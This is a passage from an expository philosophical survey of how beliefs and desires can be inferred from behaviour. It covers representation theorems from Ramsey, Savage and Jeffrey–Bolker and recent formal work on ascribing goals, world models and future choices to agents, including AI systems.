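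We can check this result with other prizes, which must give the same credence. If a gamble pays an outcome worth 8 if p is true and one worth 3 if p is false, she should find it as good as an outcome worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. If she values it at only 6, this bet gives a credence of (6 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.6, and no single credence in p fits both her preferences.

Ramsey imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty", who could offer any course of the world as a prize and convince the subject that he would deliver it. Richard Jeffrey objected that coming to believe this would drastically change the subject's beliefs before the measurement began. Elliott mentions that Richard Bradley suggests asking her to choose as if the gambles were available while keeping her other beliefs unchanged.

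Ethical neutrality is a harder problem. Ramsey defined it in terms of logical atomism, a doctrine few philosophers still hold, which says that all propositions are built from simple, independent ones. Elliott argues that on other definitions there is no good reason to think that neutral propositions exist, and that on some there is good reason to think they can't. He proves several theorems in Ramsey's style that don't require neutral propositions. A coin toss that the subject hardly cares about may be neutral enough for a practical measurement.

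### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem in 1954. He started from a set of states, which are ways the world might be, and a set of outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about. He defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In his example, which Buchak retells, a cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and wonders whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. Adding it is the act that leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and to no omelette if it is rotten. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the egg is good.

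Savage's conditions concern preferences among acts. The agent must rank any two acts, and her ranking must be transitive, so if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h. The most disputed condition is the sure-thing principle, which requires that if two acts have the same outcomes in every state outside some event, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.

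A lottery with 100 tickets shows what this rules out. The agent holds one ticket and does not know its number.

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and so do C and D. On those tickets, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. So someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Yet many people choose A over B, because A's payoff is certain, and then choose D over C, a pattern known as the Allais paradox.

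An observer cannot infer a utility for $1 million from the choices in the paradox. Suppose the agent thinks each ticket is equally likely to be drawn, and that winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $5 million has utility 1. Choosing A over B then requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 10/11, and choosing D over C requires it to be less than 10/11.

Savage also required that the agent rank outcomes in the same order whatever event has occurred, that her choice of which event to stake a prize on not depend on the prize, and that she prefer at least one option to another. Finally, the states must be divisible as finely as one likes, for example by including the results of many coin tosses in their descriptions.

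His proof then finds the credences before the utilities, whereas Ramsey's method starts with the utilities. Suppose the woman doesn't care which tickets she holds in a lottery of 100. If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on 59 tickets, but would rather stake it on 61 tickets than on rain, her credence in rain is between 0.59 and 0.61. Larger lotteries narrow the range. Once the observer has her credences, he can find her utilities with a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 for gambles with known probabilities. If she is indifferent between the middle of three outcomes and a gamble that gives the best with credence 0.7 and the worst otherwise, the middle outcome's utility is seven-tenths of the way from the worst to the best. Ramsey's method uses the same indifference to get the credence from the utilities.

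If an agent's preferences meet all Savage's conditions, exactly one credence function represents her as maximising expected utility. Her utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that if u represents her preferences, the only functions that do are those of the form a · u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. An observer therefore cannot say that she wants one outcome twice as much as another, because moving the zero point would change the ratio. He can, however, compare differences in utility. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 7 and 10, the step from the second to the third is three-sevenths of the step from the first to the second, whichever of these functions he uses. The credences are unique only if we also assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which her preferences cannot confirm.

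### The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

Savage's agent must have preferences among all functions from states to outcomes, and some of these are hard to make sense of. One of them makes the woman wet and miserable on a day without a drop of rain. Jeffrey objected to the sharp separation of acts, states and outcomes. In the theory he published in 1965, with a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, both credences and utilities attach to propositions. The agent ranks propositions as items of news, so that the woman compares the news that she takes her umbrella with the news that she leaves it. If the propositions Sᵢ cover every possibility without overlapping, the utility of A is

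u(A) = Σ c(Sᵢ | A) · u(Sᵢ & A)

The formula uses her credence in each Sᵢ given that A is true, so an act can score well merely because it is a sign of something good. This started a long dispute about how agents ought to choose. Observers face a different problem with the theory, because the same preferences can fit several credence functions.

Suppose a student is waiting for an exam result, which will be a distinction, a pass or a fail. Here are two sets of credences and utilities for her.

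| News | Credence 1 | Utility 1 | Credence 2 | Utility 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Distinction or pass | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Pass | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distinction or fail | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pass or fail | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.40 |
| Fail | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both sets of credences and utilities rank the six items of news in the same order, with the same tie in the middle. In one, she thinks a distinction and a fail are equally likely. In the other, she thinks a distinction is three times as likely as a fail, but she also dreads failing more. Her preferences therefore don't determine whether she considers one result more probable than the other.

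The second set comes from the first by a general recipe. Put the zero of the utility scale at the value of no news at all, choose a number k, and let

c′(X) = c(X) · (1 + k · u(X)) and u′(X) = u(X) / (1 + k · u(X))

Here k is one half. The recipe moves credence towards good news and adjusts the utilities to compensate, leaving each product c(X) · u(X) unchanged. It works as long as 1 + k · u(X) is positive for every proposition X that has some credence. If the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only k = 0 satisfies this condition, and her credences are unique. Otherwise, a range of credence functions fits her preferences. Bolker's theorem needs a much richer set of propositions than these six, but the recipe works there too.

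Savage's acts supply comparisons that Jeffrey's theory lacks. Suppose an observer could offer the student a choice between a prize if she gets a distinction and the same prize if she fails, and her feelings about the result itself didn't affect her choice. The observer could then find out which result she thinks more likely. James Joyce restored uniqueness to Jeffrey's framework differently, by taking as data both the agent's preferences and her judgements about which of two propositions is more probable. The observer then has to get those judgements from a source other than the agent's preferences.

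### The same conditions as demands and as premises

A prescriptive theorist has little reason to mind the student's two sets of numbers, since the same choices maximise expected utility under both. She can use a representation theorem without knowing any credences or utilities. If the preferences that meet the theorem's conditions are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some pair of credence and utility functions, then requiring someone to maximise expected utility amounts to requiring their preferences to meet those conditions. She can defend this requirement one condition at a time, for example by arguing that someone with cyclical preferences would pay for a series of trades that returned them to what they started with.

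Buchak points out that the demand is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that the agent maximise the expectation of some utility function. An agent who violates it can comply by changing any of the conflicting preferences. Someone who chose A and D in the lottery may switch to B or to C. A theorist must interpret her before saying which switch fits her existing desires, as with the buyer of the car radio.

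The observer assumes that the agent's preferences meet the conditions, as Ramsey did in 1926. If the agent chooses A and D, the observer has to treat one of the choices as a mistake, drop the assumption that she maximizes expected utility, or describe the outcomes in more detail. For example, winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse for her than simply winning nothing.

Theorists have often confused the two uses. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Richard Bradley says Ramsey's result is poorly understood partly because people have not distinguished justifying claims about rational belief from measuring degrees of belief. Ramsey himself moved from one use to the other in a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he gave up his psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people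 act to maximise expected utility.

### Whether the derived credences are the agent's own

A theorem showing that credences and utilities can describe an agent's preferences does not establish that the agent has those credences. Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) shows that preferences meeting the usual conditions also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the agent combines those degrees of belief with utilities by a different rule.

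In Zynda's example, degrees of belief run from 1 to 10 and are calculated by multiplying a credence by 9 and adding 1. Someone with credence 0.7 in p believes p to degree 7.3 and its negation to degree 3.7. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so no change of unit can turn the new numbers into probabilities. If the agent subtracts 1 from each degree of belief and divides by 9 before weighting the utilities, she has the same preferences as before. A gamble with utility 10 if p is true and 0 otherwise is still worth 7.

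Ramsey's method cannot detect the difference, because it assumes the ordinary rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that his definition of credence assumes an agent's credences in p and not-p sum to 1. The derivation of the one-half test above made the same assumption in giving not-N a credence of 1 − q.

One reply is that Zynda has only changed the notation, as when someone gives a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. In a draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks whether the alternatives are different psychological models or different ways of writing the same one. Until realists about credence can answer, he says, it is unclear what even the usual representation amounts to. The reply that only the notation differs is convincing for this example, because an observer who reports 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10 tells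 listeners who know the scale the same thing as one who reports 0.7. But the reply weakens the argument that coherent preferences show people ought to have probabilistic credences, since whether the numbers are additive then depends partly on the choice of scale. Zynda thinks that argument needs further support, such as considerations of simplicity, if degrees of belief are real quantities in the mind.

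Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a different objection in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent among all outcomes but still has opinions, and is surer of some things than of others. Ramsey's method fails for the monk because he prefers no outcome to any other, and Savage's conditions explicitly exclude him. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that theorists should treat credence as a basic concept rather than define it in terms of preference.

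Someone who defines belief in terms of preference can say that the monk's credences consist in what he would prefer if he came to want something. This is hard to verify, because acquiring desires might also change his beliefs. The monk's case is good evidence against this definition, but it does not show that preferences are poor evidence about the beliefs of people who want things.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object to using the theorems either to say what credences and utilities are or to justify the rules of rationality. They argue that every characterisation of credences and utilities based on the theorems is either inaccurate or uninteresting. People violate the theorems' conditions, as the lottery shows, so a theorist who insists on those conditions has no credences to assign to most people. A theorist can instead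 stipulate a meaning for "credence" that applies to everyone, but must then show that credences in this sense are related to what people believe. They also argue that if the theorems can't tell us what credences are, the standard argument for the rules fails too. That argument goes from coherent preferences to probabilistic credences, and it works only if the derived credences are the agent's own.

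Buchak answers part of this by holding that anyone who acts is aiming to take the means to their ends, even if they fail. We can therefore infer what an agent believes and wants from the preferences she would have if she succeeded. Meacham and Weisberg's evidence counts against the claim that people aim to maximise expected utility. But people might still aim to follow the correct norm of rationality, if it is a different norm and they come closer to following it.

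A drawback of this reply is that a different norm gives different credences. Suppose an agent is cautious in the way Buchak's theory allows, and squares her credence in the better outcome before using it as a weight. If she is indifferent between an outcome worth 7 and a gamble worth 10 if p is true and 0 if it is false, the square of her credence in p is 0.7, so her credence is about 0.84. An observer who assumed she maximised expected utility would infer a credence of 0.7. He could detect this mistake by reversing the bet, though this would not detect a rescaling like Zynda's. A gamble worth 10 if p is false and 0 if it is true is worth 3 to her if she maximises expected utility, but only about 0.27 if she is cautious.

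### From choices to preferences

All these theorems start from preferences, but an observer sees only choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2000 that choices reveal an agent's preferences only to someone who already knows what the agent believes. Stephen Butterfill illustrates the difficulty in a lecture, *What Are Preferences?* There are bananas behind one of two doors and chocolate behind the other, and someone opens the red door. Her choice suggests that she prefers bananas if she thought they were probably behind that door, or chocolate if she thought the chocolate was probably there.

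Hausman's target was revealed preference theory, which grew out of work by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938 and treats an agent's preferences as a summary of her choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this behavioural reading. She argues that it lets economists apply one theory to habit, impulse and careful thought, and to rats and pigeons, whatever mental processes produce the choices. She adds that ordinary explanations of action cite broad desires, such as wanting some coffee, whereas the preferences in decision theory concern fully detailed options, such as coffee on a morning when one isn't late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. She doubts that people have mental states so specific. But she concedes that a theorist has to describe an agent's options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, because otherwise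 a change of belief would look like an inconsistency in her choices.

That concession matters little for predicting choices, but a great deal for discovering beliefs. In Savage's terms, taking the umbrella is a function that assigns the outcome "dry and encumbered" whether or not it rains. The man sees only that the woman picks up an object by its handle. To record this as a preference for that function, he must already assume that she believes umbrellas keep people dry and that this one doesn't leak. Ramsey's experimenter has the same problem when he offers a prize if p is true, because the subject's answer is informative only if she understands the offer and expects him to honor it.

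Ramsey's method relies throughout on indifference, and a choice is also poor evidence of that. Someone who takes one of two options may prefer it, or may be indifferent and have taken it only because she had to choose. The observer can test for indifference by adding a small bonus to each option in turn. If she always takes the option with the bonus, she is close to indifferent, but this inference assumes that she wants the bonus.

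Finally, the theorems require some preferences that no choice could reveal. Buchak discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because Rome bores him. Offered only home or the mountains, he chooses the mountains, so as not to be a coward. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if staying at home when he could visit Rome counts as a different outcome from staying at home when he could go mountaineering. The theorems then require him to rank those two outcomes, and nobody can offer him a choice between them. An observer who may fill in such rankings freely and divide outcomes as finely as he likes can make any choices fit expected utility theory, and he will attribute different beliefs and desires to Maurice depending on how he fills in the rankings.

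## Different beliefs and desires that fit the same behaviour

The representation theorems require preferences among a vast number of gambles. When an observer has only an agent's behaviour, several quite different mental states usually fit it, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation it could meet.

### The door example, solved backwards

Carol and Ruth each play the game with two doors. Both start at even odds, and both value the prize at 1 and walking away at 0. Carol believes each hearing points to the correct door with probability 0.85, and she values opening the wrong door at −10. Ruth puts that probability at 0.7 and values opening the wrong door at −4. The host decides how many hearings they get, and then each must open a door or walk away.

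Let L be the size of the loss. Opening door A is better than walking away when c(A) × 1 > c(B) × L, or equivalently when the odds on A, c(A)/c(B), are greater than L. If a contestant trusts each hearing with probability t, a hearing that points to A multiplies her odds by r = t/(1 − t), and one that points to B divides them by r. Her odds therefore depend only on how many more hearings have pointed to one door than to the other.

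| Lead of one door over the other | Carol's odds (she needs more than 10) | Ruth's odds (she needs more than 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 182 | 12.7 |

Both women walk away when the lead is zero or one and open the leading door when it is two or more, so an observer could watch them play for years without seeing a difference.

Many other pairs of numbers give the same policy. A contestant waits for a lead of exactly two whenever L lies between r and r². For example, if she trusts each hearing at 0.8, r is 4 and any loss between 4 and 16 gives this policy. Even an observer who knew that her loss was 10 could conclude only that she trusts each hearing at between 0.76 and 0.91.

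The observer can distinguish Carol from Ruth by increasing the loss. If it doubles, Carol needs odds above 20 and still opens at a lead of two, where her odds are 32. Ruth now needs odds above 8, but hers are only 5.4, so she waits for a lead of three. This test assumes that the observer knows how to double the loss in utility. If the penalty is a fine, he can double the amount, but Ruth may mind the larger fine only a quarter more than the smaller one. In that case her loss is 5 and she still opens at a lead of two, so the observer can't tell her from Carol.

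He can avoid this problem with a coin. Suppose the host keeps the penalty the same but awards the prize only if a fair coin lands heads. The prize is now worth half as much to each contestant in expectation, so Carol again needs odds above 20 and Ruth odds above 8. This version assumes nothing about how they value money, but it does assume that they maximise expected utility, think the coin fair and don't care how it lands, as Ramsey's method required. It also assumes that opening the right door and getting nothing is no worse for them than walking away.

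If the observer can use chances other than a half, he can find both a contestant's trust in the hearings and her loss. At a lead of two, he lowers the chance of receiving the prize until she stops opening the door, which happens at 0.31 for Carol and 0.73 for Ruth. At a lead of one, he makes the prize certain again and lowers the chance of the penalty until she starts opening the door, at 0.57 for Carol and 0.58 for Ruth. The product of a contestant's two chances is 1/r, which gives her trust in the hearings, and her loss is r divided by the second chance.

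### Utilities that depend on the state

This calculation relies on the assumption that Carol cares equally about the prize whichever door it is behind. Without that assumption, even the lotteries don't determine her credences. Here are two sets of numbers for her.

| | Credence before listening | Opening the right door | Opening the wrong door | Walking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original ascription* | | | | |
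| Prize behind A | 0.5 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Prize behind B | 0.5 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| *Alternative ascription* | | | | |
| Prize behind A | 0.8 | 0.625 | −6.25 | 0 |
| Prize behind B | 0.2 | 2.5 | −25 | 0 |

Under the alternative ascription, Carol expects the prize to be behind A, but outcomes when it is behind B matter four times as much to her. After one hearing that points to A, she is 96 per cent sure that the prize is there. She still walks away, because opening A is worth 0.958 × 0.625 − 0.042 × 25, or about −0.46.

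The two ascriptions agree about every choice she could face, and the reason is visible in the formula for expected utility, Σ p(s) · u(A, s). Each credence appears only multiplied by a utility in the same state. Take any positive number g(s) for each state, and let

p′(s) = p(s) · g(s) and u′(A, s) = u(A, s) / g(s)

with the numbers chosen so that the new credences sum to 1. Every product p(s) · u(A, s) stays the same, and so does the ranking of every act. In Carol's case g is 1.6 for door A and 0.4 for door B. Learning doesn't break the tie, since a hearing multiplies the old and new credences in each state by the same likelihood. Lotteries don't break it either, because they scale the utilities in both ascriptions alike.

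Economists call utilities of this kind state-dependent. They would be odd in a game-show contestant but are ordinary elsewhere. Suppose a man is indifferent between a policy that pays him $1,000 next year if he is ill and one that pays him $1,000 if he is well. He may think illness and health are equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or he may think illness has a probability of only 0.2 and expect to need the money four times as much if he is ill.

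In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed finding credences in such cases by also using a person's preferences under stipulated probabilities. An observer could ask the man to suppose that illness and health are equally likely and to choose again. Assume that, in either state, the value of a small sum to him is proportional to its size. If he would then give up $4 when well to gain $1 when ill, a dollar is worth four times as much to him when ill, and his original indifference implies a credence of 0.2 in illness. The method works only if he can set his own credences aside without changing his desires. His answers also describe what he would choose in an imagined situation, so nobody can check them by watching what he does in the real one.

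### Ascribing an environment and a goal together

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) take only behaviour as given, not preferences, because they agree with Hausman that choices alone do not reveal preferences. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals.

McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist studying a system, such as an animal or a robot, that receives one of finitely many sensor values at each step and performs one of finitely many actions. The theorist knows the system's whole policy and invents an environment for it, which they call a teleo-environment. This environment responds to the system's actions with sensor values, whose probabilities the theorist chooses. At each step it also produces either a success signal or nothing, and the system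 can't see which.

The system's policy is optimal for the invented environment if no other policy has a higher probability of producing success at least once. The theorist may then ascribe to the system the belief that it is in such an environment and the goal of achieving success. The environment does not have to resemble the system's real surroundings. The same object represents both the belief and the goal, so the theorist does not specify them separately.

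In this framework, hearings in Carol's environment are right 85 per cent of the time, and success is certain if she opens the right door and impossible if she opens the wrong one. Walking away succeeds with probability 10/11, because its value of 0 lies ten-elevenths of the way from −10 (the wrong door) to 1 (the right door). As before, she should open a door only if her credence that it is the right one is above 10/11. In Ruth's environment, hearings are right 70 per cent of the time and walking away succeeds with probability 4/5. Both environments are permissible ascriptions for either woman. If an ascription fits a system now, a rule that McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering turns it into one that fits after the system's next observation.

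### Why every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal

In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for every deterministic policy there is a teleo-environment in which it is the only optimal policy, so any system with a deterministic policy behaves as if it were pursuing some goal.

The proof uses an environment that tests whether the system follows the policy. At each step, the environment sends a sensor value chosen uniformly at random. It also produces success with probability 3/4 as long as the system has acted exactly as the policy prescribes, but never after the first departure.

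A system that follows the policy gets a new 3/4 chance of success at every step. The probability that it has not succeeded after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually.

Any other policy must differ from this one after some finite sequence of sensor values. Because the values are random, that sequence has a nonzero probability of occurring. There is also a nonzero probability that the agent has not succeeded by then, in which case it never will. The other policy is therefore not certain to succeed.

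For example, suppose there are two possible sensor values and a rival policy departs only at the fourth step, after one particular sequence of three values. That sequence has probability 1/8, and the probability of no success in the first four steps is 1/256. The rival therefore fails with probability 1/8 × 1/256 = 1/2,048, which is small but enough to make it worse. If the environment had guaranteed success at the first step, the rival would have lost nothing by departing later, so the proof works only if success remains uncertain.

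A policy that randomises can't be the only optimal one if the theorist compares it with all other policies. It is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. A random policy can be the only optimal one, however, when the system has limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to turn off a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he continues at each exit with probability p, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p). He has no chance if he always turns or always continues, and the only policy that gives him his best chance, one in four, is to toss a fair coin at every exit.

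The theorem is a problem for attempts to distinguish agents from other systems by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. For example, a jammed lock that never opens is uniquely optimal in an environment where opening would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues say the result is in a sense a "no-go theorem". They also suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour by attributing such a belief to it will rarely if ever be fruitful, and acknowledge that their framework cannot determine which of the permissible ascriptions is better.

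Some ascriptions are more informative than others, which is consistent with the proof. The theorist must know the whole policy before he can construct the test environment, so the test environment tells him nothing new about what the system will do. An observer who has seen only part of a system's behaviour could construct a different test environment for each way it might continue. Ascribing credences and utilities to Carol is much more useful, because a few numbers are enough to predict what she will do after any series of hearings.

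### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help an observer who also has to work out how rational the agent is. They give the observer full knowledge of the environment and of a person's policy, and ask only what the person wants. McGregor and colleagues mostly keep the assumption of optimality and vary the beliefs and goals.

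A reward function R represents the person's desires by giving a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything about how the person turns desires into action, including biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Without restrictions on the planner, any reward function fits any policy π, because the observer can choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward. Here are some ways to split Carol's behaviour into a planner and a reward function, assuming her trust in the hearings is known.

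| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She chooses the act with the highest expected utility | To win the prize and avoid the wrong door |
| She chooses the act with the lowest expected utility | To open the wrong door and avoid the prize |
| She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Nothing |
| She takes whichever act is most rewarding at once | To do, at each moment, exactly what she does |

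Raising the stakes distinguished Carol from Ruth, but it can't distinguish these rows. A contestant who wants to lose but always chooses the option she thinks is worst for that goal acts like Carol at any stakes. An observer who knows that an agent is optimal can determine its rewards, except for their scale and zero point, by watching it in many environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this method can fail when the observer doesn't know how the agent plans.

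The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on Carol's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Carol's policy is compatible with that reward function.

To test whether simplicity would help, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Write K for this length, and consider any pair (p, R) that fits the policy. A program that outputs the pair can be turned into one that outputs the policy by adding a short instruction to apply p to R. So

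K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

It is also easy to go from the policy to one of the odd pairs. A program for the fixed routine with no desires, for instance, needs only the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere. So

K(odd pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant ≤ K(p, R) + a slightly larger constant

So no planner-reward pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the odd ones. A second argument applies to the contestant who wants to lose. Her planner and reward are Carol's with a minus sign added to each, so the two pairs have almost the same complexity.

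Both arguments depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct account of Carol's mind and every other account takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a language can express a few basic operations briefly, including applying a planner to a reward and reversing a sign. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but a language that needed many symbols to reverse a sign would be hard to defend.

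They also conjecture that the account most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the odd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A reasonable account of a real person has to specify the size of each bias. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that differ between cultures and individuals. These are good reasons to expect a long description, but they do not rule out a short one. Even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable account only ties with the odd ones on simplicity.

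Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about how people plan or what they want, and that observing behaviour cannot supply them. People presumably share some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Philosophers who recommend charity in interpretation propose one such assumption.

### Recovering a world model when the goals are known

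The observer is in a much better position if he can tell the agent what to aim at. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how to work out the probabilities that govern an environment from the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals in it. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability of moving to a new state depends only on the present state and action, and does not change over time.
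- The agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. The observer knows how it would act for each goal.
- Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. The number δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

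The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a gate that opens with probability 0.7. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then have the gate open at most r times in ten pushes, or press a right button and then have the gate open more than r times. A robot that chooses well presses the right button when r is 6, because the gate opens more than six times with probability 0.65. It presses the left button when r is 7, because the gate opens at most seven times with probability 0.62. From this switch alone, the observer can tell that the gate opens with a probability between about 0.64 and 0.74. More pushes could narrow the range.

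The robot's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best available. If δ is 0.3, the robot must still press the right-hand button at 6 and the left-hand button at 7, because the other button would bring its chance below 70 per cent of the best. If δ is 0.5, it may press either button at either value, so the observer has to look for the switch from right to left over a wider range.

In general, if P is the true probability of moving from one given state to another after a given action, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

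√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has probability 0.5 and the agent matches the best policy on all goals up to depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. If a transition is rare, the error can be large relative to its probability, so an agent can be competent without having learned rare transitions.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy puts no useful limits on the probabilities. They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that broke the fourth assumption by failing completely at some goals. The average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

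*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that chose its button by tossing a fair coin would succeed half the time whatever the value of r. If a failure rate of one half were allowed, this agent would count as competent, but we could infer nothing about the gate from its choice of button.

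These results don't conflict with the theorem about test environments, because the observer has different information in each case. In McGregor and colleagues' work, the observer knows only the agent's policy for a single, unknown goal. Richens and colleagues use known goals, and the agent's policy for each, to recover the environment. They compare this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer knows the environment and the policy and infers the goal.

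Strictly, Richens and colleagues also recover the real environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it. Their fourth assumption is that the agent succeeds in the world, which it could hardly do over many deep goals unless its policy reflected how the world works. To recover beliefs instead, they assume that the agent's policy comes within δ of optimal according to the agent's own model of the environment. The same calculation then approximates that model. The new assumption is weaker than Savage's requirement, since the agent need not rank every act and may plan imperfectly. But it still assumes that the agent is rational to some degree, has a model, and has adopted the goals it was given.

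### Predicting choices in a new setting

An observer may care more about what an agent will do when circumstances change than about what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask when past behaviour rules out a future decision.

They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to that model. A causal model specifies how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors, so it implies what would happen if someone forced a variable to a certain value. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each possible decision in the original setting are exactly right. The observer knows how often each outcome follows each decision in that setting, including decisions the agent rarely makes, and also sees the utility, which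 lies between 0 and 1. In the new setting, someone fixes a variable at a known value, and the agent knows this.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Two patients in every five have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both, and treatment 0 works for only one. The system will now treat patients who all take a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. It may seem obvious that the system will choose treatment 1.

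But the data do not show how the other three patients in five would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Some hidden factor may affect both their blood pressure and their response to treatment. The system may believe that, with the drug, treatment 0 would work for all three and treatment 1 for none. It would then expect treatment 0 to succeed in four cases out of five and treatment 1 in two, and would choose treatment 0. If it believes the opposite about the three, it will expect treatment 1 to succeed every time and treatment 0 once in five. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so he can't rule out either choice.

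Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling one out. If z is the value at which someone fixes the variable and Y = 1 means success, then in the simplest case, where the agent learns nothing else about the patient, it will certainly not choose decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_d*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here P_d gives the probabilities observed under decision d. The left side is the success rate of d if it fails for everyone whose response the data don't determine, and the right side is the success rate of d* if it works for all of them. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6. If 90 per cent of patients already had that blood pressure, and the treatments worked at the same rates among them, the comparison would be 0.9 against 0.45 + 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0.

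Observing the agent in several settings where it is grounded can tighten these limits. However, if the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. The observer also can't tell whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have fared equally well had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with that belief.

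Richens and colleagues' method would not fill these gaps. It recovers the probability of each new state after each action, but almost any such probabilities fit more than one account of which variables in a state affect which others. An agent can achieve many goals in one environment without knowing which account is correct, but once someone intervenes on one of the variables, its choices may depend on which account it believes.

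If the observer relaxes the assumptions, he can infer less about the system's preferences. In the medical example, the lowest possible value of the system's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is −0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. If its beliefs about the original setting may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the lower limit falls to −0.55. The system might also value something other than the recorded outcome. If its own measure of health is good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the recorded outcome is good, Bellot and colleagues give a lower limit of −0.64. If the observer assumes no connection between the two, the limit is −1, and he can infer nothing from the system's past choices about which treatment it will prefer.

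## Choosing between ascriptions, and whether the chosen one is true

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs assumptions about how people plan or what they want, and cannot infer those assumptions from behaviour. Philosophers have proposed such assumptions since the 1970s and taken most of them from prescriptive theory. The observer supposes, allowing for some error, that people believe, want and do what they ought to.

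### Davidson's radical interpretation

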